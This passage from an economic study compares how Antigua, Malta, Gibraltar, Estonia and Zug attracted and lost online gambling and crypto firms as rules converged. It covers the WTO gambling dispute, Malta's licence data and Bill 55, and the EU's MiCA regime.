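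Besides payment blocks, the Royal Gazette mentions stricter Antiguan regulation and the general shake-out of internet companies at the time as possible causes. Antigua had tightened its rules in mid-2001, by its own account under American pressure. The two main data series also disagree, with estimated revenue rising slightly in the year that jobs collapsed. The job count is probably the better guide. Antigua had an interest in showing a steep fall, but even the United States called the job figures less unrealistic than the revenue estimates. Antigua said the 2006 Act did massive damage, but the job count ends less than three months after the Act passed.

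The Wire Act did not change in these years. The United States ended much of Antigua's rule advantage by enforcing the existing law against new targets, especially the banks, which HavenCo's customers had also depended on. An Antiguan licence remained valid in Antigua, but it was worth much less once Americans could no longer pay the holder by card.

### The dispute at the WTO

Mark Mendel, a lawyer in El Paso, Texas, heard about Cohen's case and wrote to the Antiguan government suggesting a trade complaint. Antigua opened the dispute at the WTO (DS285) in March 2003. It argued that the United States had promised free trade in "other recreational services" in a 1994 services agreement, and that this included online betting. The United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling.

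A WTO panel sided with Antigua in a ruling published in November 2004. It had some sympathy for the American position, but held that a commitment depends on its wording, not on what one party privately intended. On appeal in April 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the Wire Act and two other federal laws broke the commitment. It also accepted that these laws were necessary to protect public morals, which can excuse a restriction on trade. The American defence failed only because a separate law let American companies take online bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies equally.

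The United States had until April 2006 to comply but did not change its laws. Antigua then asked for the right to impose $3.443 billion a year in trade retaliation, nearly three times the size of its economy, which Wohl puts at $1.2 billion in 2007, adjusted for local prices. Antigua assumed that, with free access, it would have kept its 2003 share of the world market, 21%, until 2012. The United States proposed $500,000. It started with the official figure of $47 million for a broad group of Antiguan service exports, took 7% of that to match horse racing's share of American gambling, and reduced the result further to account for Antigua's falling market share.

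In December 2007 the arbitrator rejected both methods and made two estimates of its own, one from the consultancy's revenue data and one from revenue per employee.

| Average yearly loss, 2002–06 | From revenue data | From revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in American business since 2001 | $304m | $196m |
| After removing losses to regional competitors | $164m | $128m |
| Horse-race betting only (11%) | $18m | $14m |
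| After allowing for 5% yearly growth in demand | $23m | $18m |

The arbitrators averaged the last two figures and rounded up to $21 million a year. The third line made the biggest difference. Most of the arbitrators reasoned that the United States could have complied by opening only horse-race betting to foreigners, because the Appellate Body had found fault with nothing else. One dissented, saying Antigua could reasonably assume that the whole market would open.

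### Why winning did not bring the firms back

The award allowed Antigua to suspend American copyrights, patents and other intellectual property worth up to $21 million a year, but did not order the United States to pay that sum. Antigua had asked to suspend intellectual property rights because ordinary trade sanctions would have hurt its own people more. Almost half of its imports came from the United States, yet those sales were less than 0.02% of American exports. But suspending copyright is hard to administer, and the value of a suspension is hard to measure. Wohl found in 2009 that Antigua had not yet introduced the necessary legislation.

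The rulings did not oblige the United States to let Antiguan bookmakers in. It could have complied by banning online horse-race betting at home, as Antigua itself acknowledged. Instead, in May 2007, it announced that it was withdrawing its commitment on gambling, the first time a WTO member had responded to a ruling in this way. It compensated the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia by promising open markets in services such as warehousing and postal delivery. Most of the operators had left Antigua by the time of the first ruling, and they had no reason to return while banks kept blocking their customers' payments.

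The two governments have never settled. The Jamaica Observer (2016) printed Antigua's complaint that it had received neither compensation nor market access, while the United States had collected $1.2 billion in fines and seizures from gambling operators and individuals there by 2015. That sum is more than 57 times the annual award. The US trade representative's office still lists the case as pending in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. In August 2026, *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson 2026) reported that Washington was still refusing to pay.

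Antigua has little leverage to press its claim. In November 2026 its prime minister, Gaston Browne, said the country had changed its planned UN vote on Cuba after an American warning about visa talks, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *PM says Antigua changed Cuba embargo vote due to ongoing visa talks* (2026).

### Did Antigua lose to better hosts?

The United States argued at the WTO that competition, not its laws, had cost Antigua its position. Online betting was easy to enter, and places such as Malta and Britain could offer larger workforces and access to European customers. Antigua's world share fell from 46% to 7%, which seems to support this but shows little about whether firms left, because the market was growing. Worldwide revenue rose from $3.5 billion in 2001 to $15.3 billion in 2006, much of it from poker and from players outside the United States, whereas Antigua specialised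 in American sports betting. If Antigua's revenue had stayed at its 2001 level, its share would still have dropped to about 11%.

Its neighbours are a better comparison, because Costa Rica, Curaçao and others served the same American customers under the same American laws. Revenue in the rest of Central and South America and the Caribbean rose from about $770 million to $2.1 billion in those five years, while Antigua's fell by a third. American enforcement therefore did not close the market to everybody. The arbitrator attributed Antigua's decline relative to the region to competitors, and the rest of the fall in revenue, 54% by one method and 65% by the other, to American measures. The arbitrator admitted to being "on shaky grounds" because the data were so poor.

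That split may understate the effect of enforcement. Antigua said that the three best-known recent prosecutions all involved companies with large operations in Antigua, and that many operators moved to Europe between 2001 and 2003 because they thought American prosecutors were less likely to pursue them there. If so, American enforcement also caused some of Antigua's losses to competitors. The timing fits this explanation better than it fits competition from better hosts alone, because Antigua's online gambling jobs collapsed in 2002 and Britain began licensing online casinos only in 2007. Better hosts more plausibly explain why the industry never recovered than why it collapsed.

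Antigua's early lead gave it little protection in either case. It had over 100 operators in 1999, but a bookmaker with 17 employees and some servers could move at low cost and gained little from having others nearby. In 2006 the industry still employed 442 people directly, 44% of the 2001 figure. The encyclopedia entry *Internet Gambling* counts 536 gambling sites with headquarters in Antigua in March 2005, the most of any country, although licence holders had only 628 employees.

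### When American states legalised online betting

American law eventually loosened. Online casinos or poker sites opened in a few states, including New Jersey, in 2013. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from authorising sports betting, and about thirty states have since legalised it online. Each state issues its own licences, and an Antiguan licence gives its holder no right to operate there. Customers must be inside the state's borders when they bet. New Jersey also requires online casinos to work with an Atlantic City casino and keep equipment in the city.

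The arbitrator said in 2007 that if the United States legalised online betting, it would probably admit American companies too, and that Antigua's prospects against them were a matter of "pure speculation". There was some evidence from horse racing, where American companies could already take bets online and Antiguan operators did very little business. When the wider market opened, most of the sports betting went to FanDuel and DraftKings, which already had millions of American customers from fantasy sports.

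## Malta: online gambling after other European countries issued licences

In the American account, Antigua lost its bookmakers to better hosts, including Malta. Malta has kept its industry for much longer than Antigua did. At the end of 2025, companies with a Maltese gambling licence employed about 15,000 people in a country of fewer than 600,000, according to the Malta Gaming Authority's *Annual Report 2025*. By then, most large European countries had for years required online casinos and bookmakers to hold a local licence and pay local tax.

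### One licence for the whole European Union

Malta's Remote Gaming Regulations took effect in April 2004, a few weeks before it joined the European Union on 1 May. No other member state had such detailed rules for online gambling. Licence holders needed a Maltese company and a responsible official who lived in Malta, and the regulator checked their owners and software. Supervision was therefore stricter than in Antigua. The rules were permissive mainly compared with those of the many European countries that banned online casinos or reserved them for a state monopoly.

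Gambling duty was also low. An online casino paid the equivalent of €4,660 a month for its first six months and €7,000 a month after that. A bookmaker paid 0.5% of stakes, and duty was capped at about €466,000 a year per licence. An operator that kept €50m a year after paying out winnings would have paid less than 1% of that in duty. Britain's later 15% duty would have taken €7.5m.

Foreign owners also pay little tax on their profits. A Maltese company pays 35%, but when it distributes the profit, its shareholders can usually claim back six-sevenths of the tax. On a profit of €10m, the company pays €3.5m and the shareholders recover €3m, which leaves an effective rate of 5%.

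EU membership made the licence useful abroad. Companies in one member state may generally sell services in the others, so operators in Malta opened websites in German, Swedish or Italian and argued that national bans on them broke EU law. The EU's Court of Justice never fully accepted this argument. In 2009, in a case about the bookmaker Bwin and the Portuguese football league, it held that a state could ban an operator that another member state had licensed. But a ban had to serve its stated purpose consistently, which was hard for governments to show if they advertised their own lotteries. Operators could contest the bans for years while still taking bets. Their rule advantage included the low duty and access to markets where a local competitor could not lawfully operate.

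### Licences where the customer lives

Governments gradually replaced bans and monopolies with licences of their own. France opened its market in 2010, Denmark and Spain in 2012, Sweden in 2019, and Germany and the Netherlands in 2021. Britain had licensed online gambling since 2007, but from November 2014 it required every operator with British customers to hold a British licence. A month later it began taxing operators on what those customers lost.

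This was downward convergence, because activities that had been illegal became legal under licence. It was also a customer-country rule, and it removed much of the value of a Maltese licence. In *Impact of the gaming industry on Malta's economy*, an interview published by the National Statistics Office, the office's director of economic statistics, Keith Borg, recalled that from 2021 operators needed a German licence as well as their Maltese one, and that this "affected the local market".

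The United States cut off payments to offshore bookmakers, including those in Antigua, so they lost their customers wherever they were based. A European licence, by contrast, usually lets a company stay in another member state as long as it follows the licensing country's rules and pays tax there. An operator could serve Germans under a German licence while keeping the same staff and office in Malta.

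Many customers have moved to other licences. The Malta Gaming Authority counted 39.7 million active accounts on Maltese-licensed websites in 2024 and 13.8 million in 2025, a fall of 65%. It attributes the fall to new rules in several countries, changes in which licences operators choose, and unusual circumstances at some companies. Much of the fall may be due to Brazil, which began requiring local licences on 1 January 2025. Betting's share of revenue under Maltese licences also fell, from 25.6% to 14.5%.

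Online gambling companies in Malta employed 4.7% more people at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, whereas Antigua's industry lost two-thirds of its jobs in the year that American banks widely blocked payments.

### Jobs, licences and value added

The table's 2022 figures, except those for new licences, come from the Malta Gaming Authority's *Annual Report 2024*. Most of the later figures come from the following year's report. Jobs are full-time equivalents at the end of the year.

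| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | €1,285m | €1,324m | €1,374m | €1,422m |
| All gambling licences | 358 | 326 | 323 | 311 |
| Online licences to serve players | – | 155 | 147 | 131 |
| Online licences to supply other gambling firms | – | 159 | 164 | 171 |
| New licences issued | 46 | – | 17 | 19 |
| Online jobs under Maltese licences | 10,365 | 9,609 | 10,305 | 10,115 |
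| Other online jobs at licence holders and related firms | 2,139 | 2,885 | 3,156 | 3,974 |
| Jobs in casinos, lottery and other premises | 880 | 910 | 896 | 950 |

The second row of online jobs covers staff in Malta who work on activities licensed in other countries, or for related companies that provide services to the licence holder. Their number rose by 86% in three years, while the number working under Maltese licences fell by 2%. All of the net growth in online jobs since 2022 has therefore come from work that doesn't depend directly on a Maltese licence. Some of these people may still support Maltese-licensed websites through a sister company, so the row may overstate the number of people working only on foreign-licensed activities.

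Few new companies are coming to Malta. The Malta Gaming Authority's *The MGA publishes its 2025 Annual Report and Financial Statements* records 38 applications and 19 new licences in 2025, well under half the number issued in 2022. The total number of licences still fell by 12, so about 31 must have ended. The regulator cancelled only two, so most of the rest were probably closures, mergers or departures. This resembles the band in the staying model in which few firms arrive but most existing ones stay.

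Public revenue from online gambling is falling too. Online companies paid the Authority €38.2m in fees, levies and consumption tax in 2025, 11% less than the year before. Total payments stayed at about €82m only because casinos, the national lottery and other domestic gambling operators paid more. The totals exclude taxes on profits and wages, so they understate what the government receives.

### How the figures changed between reports

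The industry's value added rose 3.5% in 2025 to €1.42bn, about 6.3% of the economy. This share was down from the 6.7% that the previous report gave for 2024, because the rest of the economy grew faster. Maltese consumer prices rose by more than 2%, so inflation probably accounted for well over half of the industry's growth.

Between its first and second reports, Malta's statistics office lowered its estimate of value added from €1,386m to €1,374m for 2024 and from €1,340m to €1,324m for 2023. Comparing the 2025 figure with the original 2024 figure therefore understates growth, at 2.6%. The revised series does not include 2022, so the table's figure for that year is probably slightly too high to compare with the others.

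The estimate that includes spillovers, the income that gambling companies create for others such as landlords, lawyers and restaurants, has a larger break. It fell from 10.1% of the economy in the 2024 report to 8.2% in the next. If the two figures are comparable, spillovers alone shrank from 3.4% to 1.9% in a year when the Authority's estimate of all jobs tied directly or indirectly to gambling rose from about 18,000 to 19,150. The drop more likely reflects a change in method than a real fall. The job estimates are not fully comparable either, because the Authority included more supplier companies in its sample in 2025.

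Before the pandemic, officials and newspapers commonly put gambling at about 12% of the Maltese economy. Later figures are about half that, but they aren't directly comparable, because statisticians have revised the national accounts and some of the work has moved into companies classed as software firms. The official figure for gambling's value added includes casinos, the lottery and online operators, including some without a Maltese licence, but not companies that only supply other gambling firms. The National Statistics Office sees a shift towards programming and services from about 2022, and puts gambling and programming together at more than 15% of the economy. That total is an upper limit on gambling's share, since many programmers in Malta have nothing to do with gambling.

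Older counts of jobs and licences are not directly comparable with recent ones. Job figures from before 2018 included outsourced and self-employed workers, and since 2022 the count of active licences has included suspended ones. Value added includes profits, many of which go to foreign owners, so jobs are a better guide to real activity in Malta. Under the current definition, jobs have risen since 2022.

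### What might hold the firms

Gambling companies in Malta can hire people who know how to set odds, detect fraud, run a poker network or answer customers in Finnish. Local law firms, auditors, data centres and payment specialists also know the industry. In a 2024 survey by the Malta Gaming Authority, about 85% of operators were satisfied with the supply of skilled staff and with local training, compared with other leading jurisdictions. The survey probably makes Malta look better than it is, because the regulator was questioning its own licence holders, and companies that had already left for lack of staff could not answer.

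The largest companies have also stayed a long time. At the end of 2023, the 100 biggest by turnover had operated in Malta for an average of 13 years, against 7.5 years for all operators. The average large company had arrived around 2010, before most European countries issued their own licences for serving customers there. These 100 companies did about 60% of all business under Maltese licences. The average excludes large operators that left, but it shows that the industry is not made up only of companies that stay briefly.

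An experienced regulator can be useful even to a company whose customers live under other countries' rules. Banks and foreign regulators want to know whether an applicant has a clean record, and in 2025 the Authority sent 58 official replies about its licence holders' standing. It can also recognise a licence from another country, which lets a company run a foreign-licensed business from Malta without a full Maltese licence. The Authority now promotes these recognition notices as a way to keep the work in Malta after the players have moved to another country's licence.

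The clearest change is the growth of suppliers, companies that sell products and services such as slot games, betting-site software or odds calculation to operators in many countries. Supplier licences rose from 68 in 2018 to 171 in 2025, when they outnumbered consumer licences, which allow companies to serve players. The exact increase is uncertain because the definition of an active licence changed, and a new Gaming Act introduced the supplier category only in 2018. But the figures since 2023 are comparable, and they show supplier licences rising from 159 to 171 while consumer licences fell by 24.

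Suppliers depend less on any one country's rules than consumer operators do. If Germany taxes online casinos more heavily, a game studio can still sell to casinos elsewhere. The studio may also gain more from having other gambling companies nearby, because they are its customers. However, suppliers pay the Maltese regulator less than operators do, which partly explains why online fees are falling.

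About three-quarters of the staff who work under Maltese licences come from abroad. People who moved to Malta for a job can move again, so the pool of specialists is less stable than it seems. Malta has taxed senior foreign specialists in gambling and finance at a flat 15%. Part of what looks like agglomeration may therefore be the effect of another tax advantage, this one for workers rather than firms.

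### Tax and legal protection

Tax is a serious rival explanation because gambling duties in customers' countries don't change the tax on profits. A company in Malta with €10m in annual profit can still keep about €2.5m more than it would under a 30% corporate tax, before any tax in its owners' countries. R in the staying condition is therefore well above zero even where gambling rules have fully converged. The global minimum tax of 15% should reduce this gap for the largest groups, but Malta has postponed it.

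The tax refund alone does not explain why companies keep 14,000 online staff in Malta. A group could hold its licences and book its profits there with a much smaller office, and hire programmers in Bucharest or Sofia for less. The Malta Gaming Authority reports rising costs and concerns about the quality of life. So much of the work remains in Malta despite this that proximity probably has some value. It is unclear how much, because the refund stayed in place while other countries' rules converged, and nobody has yet seen what the industry would do without it.

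In many countries, players who lose money at an unlicensed online casino can sue to recover it because the contract was void. Courts in Austria, where a monopoly holds the only online casino licence, have ordered Maltese-licensed companies to repay many such players. The companies' assets are often in Malta, so players who win in court often have to enforce their judgments there. EU law normally requires a member state's courts to enforce civil judgments from other member states, unless a judgment clearly conflicts with fundamental public policy.

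In June 2023 Malta amended its Gaming Act through Bill 55. The amendment prohibits certain legal actions against Maltese-licensed operators and stops Maltese courts from enforcing foreign judgments that result from them (Kyle Goldsmith, 2026, *ECJ sidesteps ruling on compatibility of Malta's Bill 55 with EU law*). This gives licence holders a new legal advantage that replaces some of the advantage they had lost.

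The shield also raises the cost of moving, M, without making Malta any more productive. An operator with large unpaid Austrian judgments against it is safer keeping its money in Malta than in a country whose courts would enforce them.

The Court of Justice has since rejected the legal theory that much of the industry relied on to grow, but it has not decided whether the shield is lawful. The April 2026 case concerned a player in Germany who lost money on slot machines and lottery bets with two Maltese companies between June 2019 and July 2021. According to the CJEU's *Online games of chance* (2026), a member state may ban such games even if another has licensed and supervised the operator, and may let players reclaim their stakes. The judges cited the special risks of gambling alone, anonymously and at any hour. Germany's switch to licences in July 2021 did not invalidate its earlier ban,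 so companies remain liable for the years before the switch. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *CJEU rules online gambling licences carry no cross border protection* reaches the same conclusion about claims for any period without a local licence.

Directors face claims too. An Austrian customer sued two directors of a Maltese casino company in liquidation, and in January 2026 the CJEU ruled that players in such cases can generally rely on the law of the country where they live, because the loss occurs there. A director with a house in Vienna or Berlin may therefore be at risk even if the company's assets are safe in Malta.

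A third case concerned the shield itself. Spielerschutz Sigma, an Austrian company that finances players' lawsuits, had paid a lawyer for an opinion on the Maltese law. She concluded that it plainly broke EU law and that Maltese courts would not apply it. When a Maltese court did apply it and refused to enforce an Austrian judgment, Spielerschutz Sigma sued the lawyer in Vienna to recover her fee and its losses. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice whether her opinion had been right. The Court declined to answer on 19 November 2026, according to the CJEU's *Vorlagen zur Vorabentscheidung* (2026). Under Austrian law, the lawyer's liability depends on whether her opinion was reasonably defensible when she gave it, so the Viennese court did not need to know whether the shield was lawful.

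*Bill 55 debate continues after ECJ sidesteps EU law question* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes an Austrian lawyer who called the Court's refusal to rule on Bill 55 "just a procedural decision" and mentioned rumours that the dispute had been made up to get the question before the Court. The European Commission's case against Malta over the law is still open, according to *CJEU declines to rule on Malta's Bill 55 shield law* (Halvorsen, 2026). Maltese courts can meanwhile keep applying the law.

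Judging by the figures, the shield is probably not the main reason the industry stays in Malta. It mainly helps consumer operators that served countries without a local licence, and their number has fallen since 2023. The growth has come from suppliers and from staff who work under other countries' licences, and their work leads to few claims of the kind the shield covers. Still, some consumer operators might have become insolvent without it, and their suppliers would have lost customers. If the Commission wins its case, the number of jobs lost will show how much the law was protecting.

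### Gibraltar after Britain's tax

Gibraltar, a British territory of about 34,000 people, is a useful comparison because its gambling companies depended heavily on one market, Britain. Large British bookmakers moved their online business there in the 2000s to avoid British duty. Britain ended that advantage in December 2014 with a 15% tax on operators' gross profit from British customers, wherever the operator was based.

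Gibraltar's operators challenged the British tax as a barrier to trade in services. In June 2017 the Court of Justice held that services sold from Gibraltar to Britain did not cross a border between member states, so the operators could not rely on the EU's free movement rules. Wery (2017), a Brussels lawyer, suggested in his commentary *Jeux en ligne* that some firms might now prefer Malta. But the British tax applied equally to all operators, including those in Malta. Britain's departure from the EU was a better reason to move, because companies in Gibraltar lost their access to other European markets. In 2019 the bookmaker bet365 announced that it would move a large part of its operations from Gibraltar to Malta.

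Rough estimates put gambling employment in Gibraltar at about 3,000 in the mid-2010s and about 3,500 a decade later. Operators may have stayed partly because they would have paid the same duty in London and a higher tax on their profits. As in Malta, the survival of the jobs is therefore only partial evidence of lock-in.

Later increases are a harsher test. Britain raised its duty on online casino games to 21% in 2019 and 40% in April 2026, and plans to raise the duty on most online sports betting from 15% to 25% in April 2027. After the rise to 40%, an online casino keeps £60 of every £100 it wins from British players, down from £79, before paying for staff, games or advertising. This shrinks the British business that Gibraltar's firms depend on. It does not make Gibraltar worse than its rivals, but a company that must cut costs may move work to somewhere with lower wages. It is too early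 to tell how many jobs the latest increase will eliminate.

### Costs to Malta

Organised crime has used Maltese gambling licences. In 2017 Italian police arrested 68 people in an investigation of a Calabrian mafia clan, and Malta's regulator suspended a bookmaker that investigators linked to the clan. The next year, a larger Italian operation against mafia betting networks, again involving companies in Malta, led to the seizure of about €1bn in assets.

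In June 2021 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, put Malta on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, where it stayed for a year. The main reasons were weak information on who owned companies and too little action against tax crime. The listing therefore resulted from what Malta offered foreign businesses in general, not from gambling alone, but gambling companies also had to explain it to their banks.

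Supervision has become more active since the early years, though the penalties are small. In 2025 the authorities completed 21 examinations of how gambling companies guard against money laundering, which led to a penalty of just under €26,500, according to the Malta Gaming Authority. The regulator's own administrative penalties that year totalled €162,520. The penalties may be small because companies mostly comply, or because Malta is reluctant to punish an industry it depends on.

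Jobs tied directly or indirectly to gambling make up about 6.5% of Malta's workforce, and other countries' decisions can threaten them. Austria is preparing a new gambling law that could raise costs for Maltese-licensed operators, the Maltese newspaper Illum reported in November 2026. EU member states must notify the European Commission of certain draft rules, and must wait longer to adopt them if another state formally objects. Malta has objected, but this only prevents Austria from adopting the law before 7 December 2026 and obliges it to respond (Tupikova 2026, *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December*).

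Malta's government has long wanted other industries to make the economy less dependent on gambling. In one attempt, it passed a set of laws for crypto companies in 2018, repeating the method that had worked for gambling in 2004.

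## Malta, Estonia and Zug: early homes for crypto firms

Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. When Malta passed its crypto laws, few countries had rules written for the industry. Companies that traded, stored or issued tokens often could not tell whether they were breaking banking or securities law, and some looked for a government that would tell them. Zug, a small Swiss canton, began attracting these companies in 2014, Estonia in 2017 and Malta in 2018.

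### Malta's "Blockchain Island"

Malta's parliament passed three laws in mid-2018. The most important, the Virtual Financial Assets Act, required exchanges, brokers and firms that hold customers' tokens to get a licence. Another created an agency to certify blockchain software, and the third set out what the agency could certify. The prime minister, Joseph Muscat, promoted the country abroad as the "Blockchain Island". Binance, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, announced in March 2018 that it would move there, just as Japan's regulator was warning it for operating without a licence.

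Companies had begun to arrive in Malta before it had a law on crypto. Christopher Buttigieg, head of supervision at the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), recalled in BusinessNow.mt's *Christopher Buttigieg* that the government decided in 2017 to make blockchain a new pillar of the economy. The MFSA's board, worried about fraud and money laundering, then told ministers that the sector needed regulating. The Act took effect in November 2018. For the first year, companies already working in Malta could continue without a licence if they notified the MFSA and followed the new rules as best they could.

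Published counts of these companies range from 26 to more than 180 because they refer to different stages of the process. Most of the figures below come from the MFSA's *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision* (2023).

| Date | Stage | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Notified the MFSA that they would use the transition | 180 |
| October 2019 | Declared that they had stopped | 89 |
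| October 2019 | Sent a letter of intent to apply | 34 |
| Spring 2020 | Named in a public warning because they had done neither | 57 |
| August 2021 | Held a licence | 11 |
| June 2023 | Had ever applied | 32 |
| June 2023 | Had ever received a licence | 15 |

The groups of 89, 34 and 57 companies add up to the original 180. When the MFSA published its list of 57 names in 2020, MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop* reported that about 70% of firms had given up on a licence. It counted 26 companies as still applying, so the figure matches 57 out of 83 (69%), which leaves out the 89 companies that had already closed or left. Of all 180, 81% never sent even a letter of intent.

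By January 2020, fourteen months after the Act took effect, the MFSA had received eight formal applications and approved none, according to Lovin Malta's *Despite 'Blockchain Island' Promises, Malta Has Yet To License A Single Crypto* (2020). The first licences followed in 2021. Of the 15 companies licensed by June 2023, three had given up their licence and one had yet to start business. Binance never applied and, according to MaltaToday, set up only a back office in Malta.

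### Was the Maltese law lenient?

Many companies found the new law too strict. Licence applicants had to go through an approved intermediary, usually a law or accounting firm. The MFSA investigated anyone who owned 10% or more of the business, traced where the founding capital came from and interviewed the officer responsible for preventing money laundering. It also checked whether the business had a real presence in Malta. Licence holders could not deal in tokens designed to hide their owners.

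Firms that passed these checks gained little. A Maltese crypto licence did not let them serve the rest of the European Union, and from 2020 Germany required firms serving Germans to hold a German licence. In early 2020 Leon Siegmund, a board member of the Malta Blockchain Association, said of the Maltese licence, "It's too expensive; it doesn't provide any value". Maltese banks, which relied on foreign banks to make dollar payments, also refused most crypto firms an account. HavenCo's customers on Sealand had faced the same problem.

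Malta was permissive mainly before November 2018 and during the transition year, when a company could operate there legally without a licence. Malta ended this advantage itself, before the EU had proposed a common law, and half the companies stopped before the deadline. Some would have failed anywhere, since the price of bitcoin fell by more than 80% between December 2017 and December 2018. But firms that had only just notified the regulator had little to lose by leaving, so the looser period brought a brief gain from novelty at best. The number of intermediaries also fell, from the 21 that MaltaToday counted in 2020 to ten by September 2023.

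Some academic critics called Malta a "blockchain haven", by analogy with tax havens. Biedermann and Moncada (2024) defend Malta's crypto Act in *Islands unchained*. They used keyword searches and a close reading to compare it with EU money-laundering rules and the European Commission's 2020 proposal for a common crypto law. They conclude that the Act respected the rule of law and that its principles reappear in the EU proposal.

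The similarity is weaker evidence of Maltese influence than it seems. Buttigieg said that Malta had modelled its Act on existing EU laws for investment firms, share prospectuses and market abuse. The Commission drew on the same laws, so the two texts would resemble each other even if neither drafter had copied the other. Comparing the texts also cannot show how strictly anyone applied them, and Biedermann and Moncada acknowledge that European evaluators remained concerned about enforcement in Malta.

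### Estonia's cheap licences

Estonia's early rules were far lighter. From late 2017, exchanges and firms that held customers' tokens needed a licence from the Financial Intelligence Unit, the agency that handles reports of suspected money laundering. A licence cost €345 and took about 30 working days to be decided, and the company did not need an office or staff in the country. Foreigners could found an Estonian company online with a digital identity card that the government had offered to non-residents since 2014. Agents soon began selling companies that already held a licence.

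By early 2020 at least 1,400 firms held an Estonian crypto licence, an estimate that adds the 1,000 or more licences Estonia withdrew during 2020 to the roughly 400 that remained at the end of the year. Estonia had become much warier of foreign money after 2018, when the public learned that about €200bn, much of it suspicious, had passed through the local branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. A reform in 2020 raised the licence fee to €3,300 and required firms to have their management and place of business in Estonia. A second reform in 2022 required at least €100,000 in capital, and €250,000 for some services. By May 2023 about 100 licences were left. *Europe Crypto Report 2026* (2026), from the commercial research firm Coincub, puts the number at 37 shortly before the old licences expired, a fall of about 97% from the peak.

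Most licence holders did very little in Estonia. The Financial Intelligence Unit estimated their turnover at about €20bn in the year to mid-2021, but its director, Matis Mäeker, complained that the country got almost no jobs or tax from it. When the unit checked firms against the 2022 rules, it found business plans copied from one application to another and directors who did not know they had been appointed. Even if all 1,400 firms had bought both kinds of licence at the original price, the state would have collected less than €1m in fees.

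The 2020 reform shows that little tied these firms to Estonia. It required an office and a local manager, which a company with Estonian staff would already have had, and most licence holders were gone within a year. Until Lithuania raised its own requirements, many providers of such licences moved there instead, and several hundred crypto companies had registered in the country by 2022.

### Why Ethereum chose Zug

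Zug had no special crypto law or licence when its first crypto companies arrived. Its company tax was among the lowest in Switzerland, and commodity traders and many foreign groups already had offices there. Johann Gevers, a South African entrepreneur, moved a payments company there in 2013 and began calling the area "Crypto Valley".

The founders of Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments, followed in 2014. They planned to sell tokens to the public to fund software that did not yet exist, and worried that American authorities might treat the sale as an unlicensed share offering. Swiss law let them set up a foundation, which has no owners, spends its money on a stated purpose and answers to a federal supervisor. Swiss officials were also willing to discuss the plan in advance. The Ethereum Foundation registered in Zug in July, and the sale raised about $18m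 in bitcoin that summer.

Other projects, including Cardano, Tezos and Polkadot, copied the arrangement, and local lawyers became experts in it. This was a kind of agglomeration, although the newcomers mostly shared legal knowledge. Developers in Berlin wrote much of Ethereum's early software, so its legal home and much of its engineering were in different countries from the start.

Zug's companies had trouble with banks as well. By 2018 Zürcher Kantonalbank, a large regional bank, had closed many of their accounts, and local politicians warned that the industry might leave. The Swiss authorities and banks then helped the companies get accounts, which Malta had failed to do. The bankers' association published guidelines for opening accounts, a smaller bank began to accept crypto companies, and in August 2019 the financial regulator licensed two new banks that specialised in crypto-assets.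 Switzerland had a much larger banking industry than Malta, and a bank there could serve crypto companies without risking the whole country's access to dollars.

The regulator had also explained in February 2018 how it would classify newly issued tokens, and a 2021 law settled how people can own and transfer securities recorded on a blockchain. Neither step relaxed the law on money laundering. Firms were therefore drawn to Zug partly because they knew which rules applied to them, and they keep that clarity when another country adopts similar rules.

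The usual figures for the cluster come from CV VC, a Zug investment firm that finances blockchain start-ups and benefits from the area's reputation. At the end of 2020 it counted 960 companies with about 5,200 employees, or between five and six per company. Its 2025 report counted 1,749 companies, of which about 41%, or just over 700, were in the canton of Zug. The rest were elsewhere in Switzerland and in Liechtenstein, as "Crypto Valley" now covers both countries. If the 2020 average still held, the companies in Zug would provide roughly 3,900 jobs, about 3% of the canton's total. But the average may have changed, and the count includes foundations with hardly any staff.

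### One crypto licence for Europe

The EU replaced its members' separate rules with the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which entered into force in June 2023 and began to apply to exchanges and other service providers on 30 December 2024. A company needs a licence from only one member state's regulator to serve customers throughout the EU and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. According to *Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)*, from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), member states could let existing companies continue under national law until 1 July 2026 at the latest. After that, unlicensed companies had to stop, and in its *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026), ESMA told national regulators to make sure licensed firms promptly took over the unlicensed companies' customers.

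MiCA set stricter rules than Estonia's first licences had, but it also opened markets that separate national regimes had divided. For Malta, the market access mattered more. Convergence in online gambling had made a Maltese licence less useful abroad, because each country began to require its own. In crypto, convergence made the licence more useful, because one that had been valid only in Malta could now give access to 30 countries. The other 26 EU members could offer the same access, though, so Malta had to compete with them to license firms.

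Zug, unlike Estonia and Malta, was outside this market. A company based outside the EU may serve a customer there without a MiCA licence only if the customer approaches it unprompted, so Swiss firms fall under MiCA when they seek EU customers. They have responded by adding subsidiaries in the EU. AMINA, a Zug crypto bank, got its MiCA licence in Austria in 2025 and kept its head office in Switzerland.

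The United States passed its first federal law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every token with cash or safe short-term assets such as government debt, and publish their reserves monthly. The law takes effect by January 2027. A foreign issuer can sell to Americans only if the US Treasury judges its home country's rules comparable and the issuer accepts American supervision. This weakens the case for issuing dollar tokens from a lightly regulated country. Tether, the largest issuer, has kept its base in El Salvador and introduced a separate token for Americans through a US bank. The Act has few provisions on exchanges, which make up most of Malta's crypto business.

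### A second chance for Malta

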